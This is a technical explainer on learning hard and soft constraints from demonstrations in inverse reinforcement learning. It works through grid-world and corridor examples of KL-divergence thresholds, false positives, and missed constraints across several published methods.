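Scobee and Sastry didn't put the threshold on the likelihood because the likelihood depends on the number of demonstrations. Suppose people split evenly between two routes and the model gives each route a probability of 0.5, which is a perfect fit. Two demonstrations have a joint probability of 0.25, and ten have about 0.001. An observer who added constraints until the likelihood reached 0.01 would stop in the first case and continue in the second, even though the KL divergence is zero in both.

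The test uses the drop in divergence rather than the divergence itself, because even a correct model can have a high divergence when there are few demonstrations, as in the room with 1,000 routes. An observer would have to forbid routes that are allowed to reach a low divergence there.

A test based on how much the likelihood rises would also avoid the objection to a fixed likelihood. Adding a constraint multiplies the likelihood of N demonstrations by e^(N × drop), so the observer could require this factor to exceed some fixed value. This would be equivalent to a KL threshold proportional to 1/N. Scobee and Sastry's threshold is fixed, so the required factor grows with N. At d = 0.1, it is 2.7 for ten demonstrations and about 22,000 for 100.

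### The grid-world experiment

Scobee and Sastry tested the threshold on their simulated 9-by-9 grid, where the agent must travel from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right corner. The reward is minus the distance travelled, so the agent prefers short routes. Actions taken from certain squares produce a feature called "green" or "blue". The true MDP has constraints on states, actions and features, and the nominal model is the same grid without them.

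The main result used 100 demonstrations drawn from the distribution that the true MDP predicts, with d set to 0.1. Scobee shows the results after one, two and six constraints, which the algorithm selected in the order given earlier. The selected constraints agreed with the true ones, although the algorithm left out some true constraints that the agent would rarely have broken anyway.

They then varied both d and the number of demonstrations, averaging each result over ten independent sets of demonstrations. They measured the KL divergence from the demonstrations to the final model and the false positive rate, which is the share of selected constraints that don't exist in the true MDP.

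Lower thresholds gave higher false positive rates because the algorithm went on to add constraints that improved the fit less. More demonstrations lowered the false positive rate and brought the predictions closer to the demonstrations. The exception was the case described earlier, with fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low d, where some of the worst results had the best fit.

Scobee and Sastry chose d = 0.1 because it kept the divergence fairly low and gave few false positives when there were enough demonstrations. They chose it on a grid where they knew the true constraints, which an observer in a real room wouldn't know. The simulated agents also followed exactly the distribution the method assumes, so the experiment doesn't show what threshold would suit people whose behaviour fits the model less well.

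Scobee and Sastry used the same threshold for the 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle. The algorithm found the obstacle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and selected three that were free. They note that adding the missing squares would require a lower threshold, which could bring in more false positives. A lower threshold would also keep the three free squares, because the algorithm selects them before the missing ones. No value of the threshold d could therefore have produced exactly the right set of squares from those walks.

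In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) used the same grid layout to test a method that learns a penalty for each state, action and feature. To compare the penalties with hard constraints, they converted each one into a probability that the element is constrained, based on its size relative to the variation in the learned rewards. An element counts as a constraint if its probability exceeds a cut-off. This cut-off replaces d and has the same scale in every environment, but the observer still has to choose it. A higher cut-off returns fewer constraints, which leaves less room for false positives but also explains less of the behaviour.

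Another option would be to stop when the gains level off. On McPherson and colleagues' slippery grid, this rule would have stopped after the fourth constraint and missed a real one. The sixth constraint was a false positive on the edge of the area the demonstrations covered, while the true constraints still missing lay outside that area. A square on the edge is easy to mistake for a constraint because the model predicts that a few people will cross it, and a limited number of demonstrations may include none of them.

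### Why few demonstrations lead to false positives

The algorithm can select a candidate constraint that doesn't bind the real agent only if every demonstration happens to satisfy it. If the current model is right, the probability of this is (1 − p)^N, as given earlier, which equals e^(−Nd) for a candidate exactly at the threshold.

| Demonstrations | Chance that all miss an innocent candidate at d = 0.1 |
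|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 0.00005 |

Demonstrations are less likely to avoid a candidate with a larger mass by chance, so these figures are upper limits on the probability of a false positive for any single candidate that passes the test but is not a true constraint. The threshold gives little protection against such false positives with ten demonstrations, but they are very unlikely with 100.

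This explains the pattern on the grid. At d = 0.01, a candidate that is not a true constraint needs a mass of only about 1% to pass, and five demonstrations will all miss it about 95% of the time. Each such candidate that the algorithm adds makes the demonstrations slightly more likely, so the fit improves as false positives accumulate. Extra demonstrations help by crossing unconstrained squares, which removes them as candidates.

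The observer also has to allow for the number of candidates. Even if each one is unlikely to pass by luck, one of 90 might. The union bound is a standard rule that the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their separate chances. For K candidates, the chance that any innocent candidate at or above the threshold escapes every demonstration is therefore at most K e^(−Nd). To keep this below a chosen level δ, the observer needs

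d ≥ ln(K/δ) / N.

With 90 candidates and δ = 0.05, this gives a threshold of 0.075 for 100 demonstrations and 0.75 for ten, so with ten a candidate would have to remove more than 53% of the probability. Scobee and Sastry's threshold of 0.1 satisfies the bound only with at least 75 demonstrations, so it was safe for their main result but not for the smallest sets they tried. The bound is conservative because it counts two neighbouring squares separately even if almost everyone who crosses one also crosses the other.

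The calculation assumes that the demonstrations come from the current model. In the first round this is the nominal model, so the assumption is true only if the agent has no constraints. Real constraints can also keep an agent away from a place that is not itself constrained. In the earlier furniture example, the nominal model gives about a one in a thousand chance that ten people all miss the carpet, but with the furniture in the way they are certain to miss it.

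In later rounds, the observer has already used the same demonstrations to build the current model, and an early mistake makes further ones more likely. Suppose a false positive removes half the probability. An allowed square that accounted for 6% of the nominal probability, none of it shared with the false positive, now accounts for 12% of what remains. It therefore passes the threshold of 0.1, which it would not have passed in the first round.

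The bound is more useful for predicting where the algorithm will stop. With probability at least 1 − K e^(−Nd), the demonstrations cross every innocent candidate whose mass under the true model exceeds the threshold. If the algorithm then reaches a model that makes the same predictions as the true one, it will stop there, because each remaining innocent candidate is either incompatible with the demonstrations or has too little mass to be selected. However, the argument does not guarantee that the algorithm will reach such a model without selecting false positives on the way.

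### A threshold that depends on the number of demonstrations

The penalty on size discussed earlier leads to a similar rule. If each extra constraint makes a set less plausible by a factor of e^α, a constraint is worth adding when its KL drop is greater than the threshold d = α/N. At α = 3, the threshold is 0.3 for ten demonstrations and 0.03 for 100.

Keeping the threshold d fixed at 0.1 is the same as setting α to N/10. This gives each state, action and feature a prior probability of being forbidden of 27% with ten demonstrations and 0.005% with 100. The prior shouldn't depend on how many demonstrations the observer is about to see, so a fixed threshold is hard to justify as a test of whether a constraint is real.

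A fixed threshold can also reject a constraint that is almost certainly real. Suppose the model predicts that 5% of demonstrations will cross a square, but none of 1,000 does. The chance of this would be about 5 × 10⁻²³ if the square were allowed. Yet adding the constraint lowers the KL divergence by only 0.051, so the algorithm leaves it out at d = 0.1.

That might still be what the observer wants. A constraint with a small drop barely changes the predictions, so someone who wants a short description of the main obstacles may prefer to ignore it, but a robot that will use the list to avoid hazards probably shouldn't ignore it. The observer could require a candidate to pass both a fixed threshold for how much it changes the predictions and a threshold proportional to 1/N for how strong the evidence is.

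### The probability that one constraint is real

Stocking and colleagues wanted to know how confident to be in the top-ranked candidate, so they calculated its probability directly. They assume that there is at most one constraint and that, if there is one, it is the top-ranked candidate. Let π be the prior probability that this constraint is real. If it is real, every demonstration avoids it with probability 1. If it isn't, all N demonstrations avoid it by coincidence with probability (1 − p)^N. Bayes' rule then gives

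P(real | N demonstrations avoid it) = π / (π + (1 − π)(1 − p)^N).

Their paper has a minus sign in the denominator where Bayes' rule gives a plus. The minus sign must be a mistake, since it can produce probabilities greater than 1. For example, with π = 0.1, p = 0.2 and ten demonstrations, the paper's formula gives 29.7. The correct formula gives 0.51 after ten demonstrations and 0.91 after 20.

The table uses the same prior of 0.1 for candidates of different sizes.

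| Eliminated mass | 5 demonstrations | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.095 (drop of 0.1) | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.91 | over 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

With ten demonstrations, a candidate constraint that barely passes Scobee and Sastry's threshold is still more likely to be false than real. The probability that it is real reaches 95% with 52 demonstrations.

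Each demonstration that avoids the candidate multiplies the odds that it is real by 1/(1 − p), or 1.25 when p is 0.2. The KL drop is the logarithm of this factor, so it measures the evidence from each demonstration, and N times the drop measures the total. An observer could stop when the best candidate's probability of being real falls below 95%. With a prior of 0.1, this means stopping when the KL drop is below about 5.14/N, a threshold that again shrinks as demonstrations accumulate.

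The prior must be the probability of this particular constraint. Stocking and colleagues had 100 candidate cells. If the observer thinks there is a 10% chance that one of them is forbidden but doesn't know which, each cell has a prior of only 0.1%. With p = 0.2 and 20 demonstrations, the formula then gives 0.08, instead of the 0.91 it gives with a prior of 10%. The observer picked this cell from 100 because the demonstrations avoided it, so the evidence must be strong enough to account for the number of candidates, as with the union bound.

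Assuming a single constraint can also give false confidence. In the furniture example, the carpet has an eliminated mass of 0.5. With a prior of 0.1 and ten demonstrations, the formula gives it a 99% probability of being forbidden, although people are free to walk on it. The formula compares the carpet only with the possibility of no constraint, and leaves out the pieces of furniture that explain the detours. Stocking and colleagues acknowledge that allowing for more constraints quickly makes the calculation intractable, and leave that case to future work.

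Later work lets the user choose the confidence level. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that takes demonstrations and a desired confidence level, and returns a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that confidence. The method can also report that there are too few demonstrations for this. Liu and colleagues point out that someone who can collect demonstrations as needed could use this report to decide when to stop. The method's guarantee protects against forbidding too little, whereas the union bound protects against selecting constraints that don't exist. A constraint that forbids everything would satisfy the method's guarantee, so Subramanian and colleagues also consider whether the resulting policy performs well enough.

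### Stopping too early

The algorithm tests candidates against the threshold one at a time, so it can miss an obstacle made of many small parts. Suppose a wall covers ten cells, and a different 9% of trajectories crosses each cell under the nominal model. The remaining 10% go round the wall, as do all the demonstrations. Forbidding the whole wall would remove 90% of the probability, a KL drop of 2.30. But forbidding the first cell gives a drop of only 0.094, so at d = 0.1 the algorithm stops in the first round and returns no constraints.

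Only the first cell falls short of the 0.1 threshold. If the observer added it anyway, each of the other nine would account for a larger share of what was left. The second would have a drop of 0.104, the third 0.116, and the tenth 0.642. Lowering the threshold to 0.09 would therefore change the result from no constraints to all ten.

The result also depends on how finely the observer divides the floor. If each candidate covered two neighbouring cells of the wall, the first would remove 18% of the probability, for a drop of 0.198, and the algorithm would go on to select all five candidates. If the observer instead cut each cell in half, the first drop would be only 0.046. For any fixed threshold, a fine enough grid makes this wall undetectable.

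Stocking and colleagues recommend candidate regions of equal size because a larger region can account for more of a demonstrator's detours, so it tends to have a larger p even when it isn't the true constraint. In their pendulum experiments, they used the same candidate regions with tables of different sizes, which shows that the candidates don't have to match the grid. An observer can therefore model movement on a fine grid and use larger regions as candidates, so that refining the grid doesn't make each candidate too small to pass.

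The algorithm can also stop just before a large drop when candidates overlap. In the furniture example, a threshold of 0.65 would make the algorithm select the carpet and stop at the second round, before the third drop, which is the largest.

One remedy is to look several rounds ahead and compare the average drop with d. For the wall, the average is 0.099 after two rounds and 0.105 after three, so an observer who looked three rounds ahead would continue. But looking ahead also makes the observer more likely to accept false positives, because it means testing groups of candidates, which far outnumber single candidates.

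The union bound gives a rough estimate of how many demonstrations each approach needs. Suppose the wall's ten cells are among 92 candidates and the observer again sets δ to 0.05. Testing one cell at a time, with a threshold that shrinks as 1/N, takes 80 demonstrations before the first cell of the wall passes. Testing every possible group of ten takes only 15, because adding the whole wall produces a much larger drop, but the observer would have to check about 7 trillion groups. If the observer has a list of 100 plausible walls that includes the real one, four demonstrations are enough.

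## When the method forbids too much

As described earlier, small samples and redundant greedy choices can produce false positives. So can the layout of the space, a wrong reward, candidates of different sizes or the choice of task, and more demonstrations of the same kind don't always correct these errors.

### The obstacle experiment

In the test with 16 human volunteers, the algorithm wrongly marked three free one-foot squares of floor as forbidden. Scobee and Sastry had fitted a distance-based reward to walks across an empty floor, then used walks around an obstacle to look for forbidden squares. The algorithm found the obstacle in the middle of the floor but left some of the obstacle's squares unmarked.

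The unmarked squares of the obstacle did little harm to the predictions, because the constraints the algorithm had selected already made visits to those squares unlikely. The algorithm didn't add them for the same reason, since forbidding a square that few predicted routes reach removes too little probability to pass the threshold.

The three free squares matter more to someone who wants to reuse the list, since a robot that planned with it would avoid empty floor. Scobee and Sastry call these squares spurious but don't say what caused them. The volunteers may have missed them by chance. If each volunteer walked once, the probability that all 16 would miss a free square that only just passes the threshold of 0.1 is about 20%.

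### A nearby square stands in for the real one

Suppose a corridor contains a square h and, beyond it, a forbidden square k. Half of all trajectories in the nominal model pass through h. Most of these continue through k, but a few leave by a safe side exit.

| Route | Nominal model | With k forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Through h, then k | 0.45 | 0 |
| Through h, then the side exit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Avoiding the corridor | 0.50 | 0.91 |

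The eliminated mass is 0.50 for h and 0.45 for k, so the greedy rule selects h unless a demonstration rules it out. Only a demonstration that uses the side exit can rule out h, and real agents use that exit 9% of the time. The probability that none of ten demonstrations uses it is 0.91¹⁰, or about 0.39.

In that case the algorithm forbids h. Every route to k went through h, so the mass of k falls to zero and the algorithm never selects it. The result wrongly closes h, a safe exit, and wrongly leaves k open to a robot that approaches from the other end on a different task.

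The usual checks don't reveal the mistake. If nothing in the corridor were forbidden, ten people would all avoid h only about one time in a thousand, so an observer who compares "h is forbidden" with "nothing is forbidden" will be confident about h. But the evidence for h over k is weak. Forbidding h makes each demonstration only 1.1 times as likely as forbidding k does, and all ten together 2.6 times as likely. An observer could catch the mistake by comparing the most likely candidate with the next most likely ones before accepting it, and treating any within a small factor of it as still possible.

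More demonstrations also help. With 30, the chance that nobody leaves by the exit falls to 0.06, and with 32 it drops below 0.05. If even one person leaves by the exit, h is incompatible with the demonstrations and the rule selects k.

If the corridor has no side exit and people can't turn back, the two squares are tied, like those in the one-way corridor described earlier, and more demonstrations of the same task can't separate them. Data from another task might distinguish them. For example, someone whose errand ends with a wait at h would show that h is allowed.

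### Places where failure is already unavoidable

Qadri and colleagues proved more generally that, under ideal conditions, constraint learning recovers exactly the backward reachable tube of the failure set. This tube contains the failures themselves and every state from which the agent can no longer avoid them. Without the side exit, h is in the tube of k.

Their proof concerns a method that trains a classifier, not the greedy rule. The classifier compares the states that an unconstrained agent visits with the states that the expert visits. Its best possible score for a state s is

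ln( share of the unconstrained agent's visits / share of the expert's visits ).

Both agents act with some randomness, as in the exponential formula, so the unconstrained agent visits every state at least occasionally. The expert does the same outside the tube but never enters it, because it would then be certain to fail. The score is therefore infinite inside the tube and finite everywhere else.

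The theorem assumes a perfect solver and exact visit frequencies, which would take unlimited demonstrations. In the corridor with the side exit, h is outside the tube, and an unconstrained agent passes through it 5.5 times as often as the expert does (0.5 against 0.09). Because this ratio is finite, an ideal learner would not forbid h. But when none of ten demonstrations uses the exit, the observed ratio is infinite and h looks just like a member of the tube. The theorem therefore explains the tie in the closed corridor, while the mistake in the corridor with an exit comes from too little data.

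A classifier labels every state in the tube, whereas the greedy rule may select one square, after which the others have no mass left. The greedy rule's list can then contain only h or only k, and either list gives the same predictions for this task.

Qadri and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated car driving around a circular obstacle, using demonstrations from about 200 pairs of starts and goals. One version could change speed and direction quickly, and the other had less than half as much control. They computed the true tube for each car separately and compared it with the learned constraint. The agile car's tube nearly matched the obstacle, while the other car's was larger. The learned constraint resembled the tube in both cases. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to parts of the space that the demonstrations hardly covered.

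This matters when someone transfers a constraint to another vehicle. The less agile car has to start turning early, so its learned constraint includes a margin around the obstacle. An agile car that obeys the same constraint will stay out of places it could have driven through safely. It also has to avoid any state from which it would inevitably enter the margin, which makes it even more cautious.

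Transfer from a more agile car to a less agile one is safer. A very agile car's constraint is almost the same as the obstacle, and a less agile car can work out its own margin from that. Qadri and colleagues argue that a constraint learned from a moderately agile car would still make a less agile one too cautious. That doesn't seem to follow if the less agile car can do only some of the things the other can. Any state from which the more agile car must crash is then also one from which the less agile car must crash, so avoiding it doesn't make the less agile car too cautious.

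To recover the obstacle itself, they propose, as future work, collecting demonstrations from vehicles with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. This would keep the obstacle but tend to remove the margins, which differ between vehicles.

### A dislike that looks like a prohibition

The algorithm computes the eliminated mass from the nominal model, so a wrong reward gives a wrong mass. Suppose the model sends half of all trajectories through a muddy square. People are free to cross it but dislike the mud, so only 5% do. Ten demonstrations will all miss the square with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If they do, the KL drop from forbidding the square is 0.693, far above a threshold of 0.1, so the algorithm forbids it.

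If the reward had included the dislike, the algorithm would not have forbidden the square. Routes through the square would have had a total probability of 0.05, so forbidding it would have reduced the KL divergence by 0.051, which is below the threshold. Under the exponential formula, a penalty of ln 19, or about 2.94, on each of these routes lowers their total probability from 0.5 to 0.05.

Someone who crosses the mud will eventually correct the error, but the chance that nobody has crossed falls below 5% only after 59 demonstrations. In the meantime, the wrong model makes the observer overconfident. Under that model, the chance of ten people all avoiding an allowed square is about one in a thousand, when the real chance is 60%.

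A wrong β has a similar effect. In the earlier room with a 4-step straight route and a 5-step detour on either side, suppose people choose carefully, with β = 3, but the observer assumes β = 1. With no obstacles, there is a 39% chance that all ten people go straight. In that case, the algorithm forbids both detours, because the observer expected 21% of people to take each one. Forbidding the left detour gives a KL drop of 0.238, and then forbidding the right one gives 0.313. With the correct β, each detour has a mass of only 0.045 and the algorithm selects neither.

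If the observer assumes too high a β, the algorithm may wrongly forbid the shortest route instead. An observer who assumes β = 3 expects 91% of people to go straight. If people's true β is 1, a single walker takes one of the detours 42% of the time, and the algorithm then forbids the straight route. More data makes this error less likely, since three walkers would all take detours only 8% of the time.

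*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) describes the same problem in a related method. The method starts from a reference controller, which steers a robot towards its goal without considering safety, and treats the expert's departures from it as evidence of danger. If the expert departs for some other reason, the method marks the safe states that the expert skipped as forbidden, which makes the learned constraint stricter than the true one.

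This could explain the three free squares in the obstacle experiment, although the published results can't confirm it. Scobee and Sastry fitted the reward to walks across an empty floor, which can show how much people dislike extra distance but not how much room they like to leave around an obstacle. If the volunteers kept well away from the obstacle, the model would predict more walks right beside it than there were.

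The usual remedy is to learn the reward and the constraints together. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) does this for groups of people who obey the same constraints but have different preferences. Its algorithm repeatedly estimates how likely each demonstration is to come from each type of person, adjusts each type's reward to fit, and then greedily adds forbidden squares that make the whole set of demonstrations more likely.

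The researchers tested the algorithm on a small simulated grid with patches of grass, rock and water. Ten demonstrations came from an agent that preferred grass and ten from one that preferred rock, with the labels removed. Neither agent could enter the water. The researchers set the number of agent types to two, and the algorithm learned each type's preferences and marked the water squares as forbidden. On a 5-by-5 grid, its mean squared error for the constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for maximum-likelihood constraint inference with a fixed reward. If each square counts as either 0 or 1, the algorithm got less than one square wrong on average, while the fixed-reward method got about six wrong.

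Learning a reward seems to matter more here than separating the two types of agent. In a further test with 50 sets of demonstrations, Shah and colleagues learned a single reward for all the agents. The error was 0.0267, compared with 0.0233 for two rewards, a small difference given how much the results varied between sets.

The algorithm still produced false positives in the version with two rewards, where about 13% of the squares it marked as forbidden were actually free. Shah and colleagues show an example in which it forbids ordinary squares that neither agent visited. They also warn that if the threshold is too low, the algorithm can treat a square as a wall when the agents merely disliked it.

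Learning the reward can't remove this problem completely, because a prohibition always fits an unvisited square at least as well as a dislike does. In the mud example, the chance that all ten people avoid the square is 60% under the correct penalty and 100% under a prohibition. The prohibition's likelihood is therefore still 1.7 times as high, and only the threshold or a prior against extra constraints stops the observer from adding it. The algorithm also has to learn the penalty, which it can estimate if people sometimes cross other muddy squares. If this is the only muddy square and nobody crosses it, the demonstrations don't distinguish a strong dislike from a prohibition.

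### Larger regions remove more probability

Stocking and colleagues recommend candidate constraints of equal size, because a larger one tends to remove more probability even when it isn't the true constraint.

For example, suppose a single forbidden square has a mass of 0.30. Another candidate is a block containing that square and three free ones. Each free square accounts for a further 0.04 of the trajectories, with no overlap, so the block has a mass of 0.42. The greedy rule will choose the block if no demonstration has crossed the free squares. Agents that avoid the forbidden square cross one of the free ones 17% of the time (0.12/0.70), so ten demonstrations all miss them with probability 0.15, and 20 with probability 0.02. Once the algorithm has selected the block, the single square has no mass left, so the algorithm never selects it, even though it is the more accurate description.

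If the candidates were the four single squares, the algorithm would select the forbidden one first. Each free square would then have a mass of 0.04/0.70, or 0.057. Adding any one of them would lower the KL divergence by 0.059, so none would pass a threshold of 0.1. The algorithm selects the free squares only as part of a block with the real constraint.

Regions of equal area can still have different probability masses. A square on the direct line to the goal has far more mass than one in a corner, and it should, because avoiding it is more surprising. Making the regions equal in size removes only the advantage that comes from how the observer drew them. All the candidates in the obstacle experiment were one-foot squares, so unequal sizes can't explain its three false positives.

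Sometimes the observer needs candidates of different sizes, for instance to consider a piece of furniture as a whole or a rule such as "keep off the grass". The penalty on size discussed earlier can then require more evidence for larger candidates. Suppose the penalty is α = 3 for each square covered. The block's penalty is 9 higher than the single square's, and each demonstration that avoids the free squares favours the block by only 0.188. The observer would need 48 such demonstrations before preferring the block. If the free squares are free, the chance that 48 demonstrations in a row avoid them is about one in 8,000.

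The same penalty makes it very hard to infer a real rule that covers a large area. A ban on walking on a lawn of forty squares would incur a penalty of 120, even though such rules are simple and common. Scobee and Sastry suggest counting each feature as a single minimal constraint, which would reduce the lawn rule's penalty to 3. That suits rules people could state in a few words. The block of four squares in the example has no such description, so it makes sense to penalize each square separately.

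### One task leaves most places unvisited

People walking from one door to another reveal very little about the far corners of the room. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that this is the main weakness of learning constraints from a single task. With only one task, the best fit can forbid everything the expert didn't do, even though the aim is to find what is unsafe.

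They include Scobee and Sastry's work in this criticism. The greedy algorithm does guard against the problem by ignoring unvisited squares whose masses are below the threshold. But the threshold protects only squares that are unimportant for this task under the model. If the observer applies the same list of constraints to a task that passes through other parts of the room, a single false positive could block the best route.

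Chou and colleagues had already posed the problem of learning one constraint from several tasks. In their example, cars must avoid the scene of an accident wherever they are going. People pass through different places in different tasks, so a square that is rarely used in one task may be used often in another.

The greedy rule can use demonstrations from several tasks with little change. The observer keeps a separate nominal model for each task but a single list of constraints. A demonstration from any task rules out every candidate it violates. Adding a candidate raises the log-likelihood by the sum, over tasks, of each task's number of demonstrations times its KL drop.

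Suppose a free square has a mass of 0.1 in one task and 0.4 in another. Ten demonstrations of the first task all miss it with probability 0.35, while five demonstrations of each task all miss it with probability 0.05. In the corridor example, one demonstration of a second task whose goal lies beyond the side exit would show that h is allowed, because everyone doing that task has to walk through h.

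Kim and colleagues use a different algorithm, a game between a learner and a constraint. For each task, a learner finds the behaviour that earns the most reward under the current constraint. The algorithm then uses the data from all the tasks together to update the constraint, so that it penalises what the learners did and the experts did not. The two steps repeat until the constraint can no longer separate the learners from the experts.

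One experiment used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls the learner had to infer. Each of the ten tasks led from a start on the left to a goal in the rightmost column. A network trained on one task learned false walls that would have stopped the robot from completing more than half of the tasks. Training on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the real walls.

Training ten separate networks and combining their outputs did not work, whether by averaging them or by taking the highest score for each place. This makes sense if each network had already wrongly marked places its own expert didn't visit as walls. Taking the highest score keeps any false wall that appears in even one network. Pooling the data avoids this, because one expert's path through a place is evidence against a wall there for every task.

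Adding more tasks still doesn't guarantee recovering the exact constraint. Kim and colleagues give a condition under which the experts' behaviour identifies the constraint, but it requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, which could mean 648 on the 9-by-9 grid. The constraint must also limit the reward every expert can earn, and no expert's behaviour may be a mixture of the others'. They consider these requirements too demanding and offer a weaker guarantee. If future tasks come from the same distribution as the observed ones, an agent that uses a constraint learned from enough tasks will be nearly as safe as the experts on average.

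Pooling also assumes that the same constraints apply to everyone. If cleaners may enter a laboratory and visitors may not, a single demonstration in which a cleaner enters it removes the laboratory from the list of candidate constraints for visitors too.

### Looking for better routes that nobody took

Another way to avoid forbidding every unvisited place is to ask whether going there would have been worthwhile. The expert's choice needs explaining only if they passed up a better route, in which case they probably had a reason. Chou and colleagues used this idea in 2018 when they sampled trajectories that scored better than the demonstration on the expert's objective. In October 2026, Glen Chou and two others extended it to systems whose dynamics the observer doesn't know.

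Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, first train a model of how the system moves, using only the safe demonstrations. They then randomly change the expert's actions in short stretches of each demonstration. The model predicts where the changed actions would have led and how much reward they would have earned, including an estimate of what the agent could still earn afterwards. If an altered stretch, which they call a counterfactual trajectory, scores higher than the original, they treat it as a likely violation and train a neural network to give its states a high constraint score on average.

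The inference is provably valid when the expert is perfectly optimal and the estimates are exact. If an altered stretch earned more without breaking a constraint, the expert could have done better by following it, which contradicts the assumption of optimality. The proof shows only that the stretch breaks a constraint somewhere, not at which step. The method raises the average score of the whole stretch, so it can attribute part of the violation to safe states.

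The training combines this with evidence from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, equations that an optimal plan under constraints must satisfy. Roughly, if a small change to the plan would earn more reward, a constraint must be blocking that change. This gives evidence about the places where the expert reached a limit.

In the room with three routes, when all ten people go straight, an observer using the greedy rule with too low a β forbids both detours because the model predicts that some people would take them. The counterfactual method would find no evidence against either detour, since both are longer than the route people took. But it relies more heavily on the expert being optimal. A person with β = 1 takes a detour 42% of the time for no particular reason, and the counterfactual method would treat a single detour as evidence that the straight route is forbidden, while the exponential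 formula allows for such lapses.

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with two others on four simulated mazes. They measured the overlap between the predicted and true unsafe regions as the area in both divided by the area in either. Their method averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for the main rival and 0.379 for the other, even though both rivals also had data that could include violations. However, the overlap gives little evidence about whether a method forbids too much. For every method, the researchers counted the highest-scoring 15% of positions as unsafe, so the test measured how well each method placed the unsafe region when all of them forbade about the same amount of floor.

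A better test is whether an agent can still reach its goal while obeying the learned constraint. In the Wide maze, a planner using the new method's constraints reached the goal from an average of 17.7 out of 20 starting points, compared with 18.3 for the main rival. In the Zigzag maze, the figures were 18.7 and 17.3. In both mazes, the planner spent less than half as much time in truly unsafe places with the new method's constraints.

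The results were more mixed on five simulated robots with many more dimensions. Violations were between 35% and 97% lower than with the main rival on all five, but reward rose on only two and fell on the other three. On one four-legged robot, violating steps fell from about 88 per thousand to about 3, while reward fell from 1,257 to 1,130. Some of the lost reward may have been available only by breaking the rules, and some may have been lost by avoiding places that were safe, but we can't tell how much from the total reward.

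The method assumes the observer knows the reward, so it can still mistake a dislike for a prohibition. In the mud example, a trajectory straight across the square would appear to earn more than the expert's detour, and the method would count it as a violation. The method also depends on the learned model being accurate away from the demonstrations, where there is no data to check it. If the model wrongly predicts that a shortcut would work, it looks as if the expert avoided the shortcut because of a constraint.

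## When the method forbids too little

The algorithm can also miss real constraints. The threshold explains some of these omissions, such as the ten-cell wall and the unmarked squares of the volunteers' obstacle. Others can happen because a demonstrator broke the constraint, the task gave nobody a reason to break it, it isn't on the list of candidates, or the agent's actions have random results.

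### One violation removes a true constraint

Suppose 1% of trajectories show a rule being broken, because of carelessness or a sensor error. The compatibility condition discards the rule after a single violation, so it is still a candidate after N demonstrations with probability 0.99^N. The table compares this rule with a free square that barely passes the threshold of 0.1.

| Demonstrations | True constraint is still a candidate | Free square is still a candidate |
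|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 300 | 0.05 | almost 0 |

More demonstrations make this error worse, although they protect against false positives. After 300 demonstrations, the method has almost certainly discarded the true constraint. The problem also grows with the number of rules. If people have five rules and break each one independently 1% of the time, the chance that the method discards none of them after 100 demonstrations is under 1%.

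An observer with 300 demonstrations could split them into six sets of 50 and run the algorithm on each. The true constraint would remain a candidate in about 61% of the sets and the free square in under 1%, so a constraint that appears in several runs is probably real.

Filtering out the failures beforehand would also work, but the observer would have to recognise them without knowing the rule. Scobee and Sastry hoped to relax the condition because people often record trajectories without labelling them as successes or failures.

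### Penalties instead of prohibitions

People sometimes violate a real constraint deliberately, as when a driver breaks the speed limit in an emergency. To learn how people make such trade-offs, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) replaced prohibitions with penalties in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*. Their method subtracts a penalty from the nominal reward for each state, action and feature, and adjusts the penalties to make the demonstrations as likely as possible.

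For each element, the adjustment compares how often it appears per trajectory, on average, under the current model and in the demonstrations. If the model's average is higher, the penalty goes up. The adjustment stops when the two averages match.

For example, suppose half of the nominal trajectories cross a square once, but only one of 100 demonstrators does. A penalty of ln 99, or about 4.6, lowers the predicted share from 50% to 1%. This reduces the KL divergence by 0.637, compared with 0.693 for a prohibition that nobody breaks. The one violation therefore makes the reduction about 8% smaller, whereas the compatibility condition would reject the constraint entirely.

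The formula that turns a penalty w into the probability mentioned earlier is

1 / (1 + exp(−(w − σ)/σ)),

where σ pools the standard deviations of the nominal and learned rewards. A penalty equal to σ gives 0.5, and a penalty of about 1.4σ gives 0.6. Oddly, a penalty of zero still gives 0.27, so these numbers work better as a ranking than as literal probabilities.

Glazier and colleagues tested their method on Scobee and Sastry's grid, with the same hard constraints and deterministic moves, and averaged the results over ten independent sets of demonstrations. Like Scobee and Sastry, they measured the false positive rate and the KL divergence from the demonstrations. With a cut-off of 0.6, their method beat the greedy algorithm's best result when there were few demonstrations and roughly matched it when there were more. In a follow-up a year later, they described the two methods' KL divergence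 as on par, so the gain seems to be mainly a lower false positive rate.

That comparison doesn't show how the method handles violations, because the demonstrators on that grid never broke a constraint. Glazier and colleagues came closer in a second set of tests, which used random grids with six penalised squares each. Every action had a 10% chance of failing and producing a random action instead. The penalty was 50 for entering a penalised square and 4 for an ordinary straight step. Agents would therefore rarely enter a penalised square on purpose, so most violations must have come from failed actions. False positives and false negatives both fell sharply as the number of demonstrations grew.

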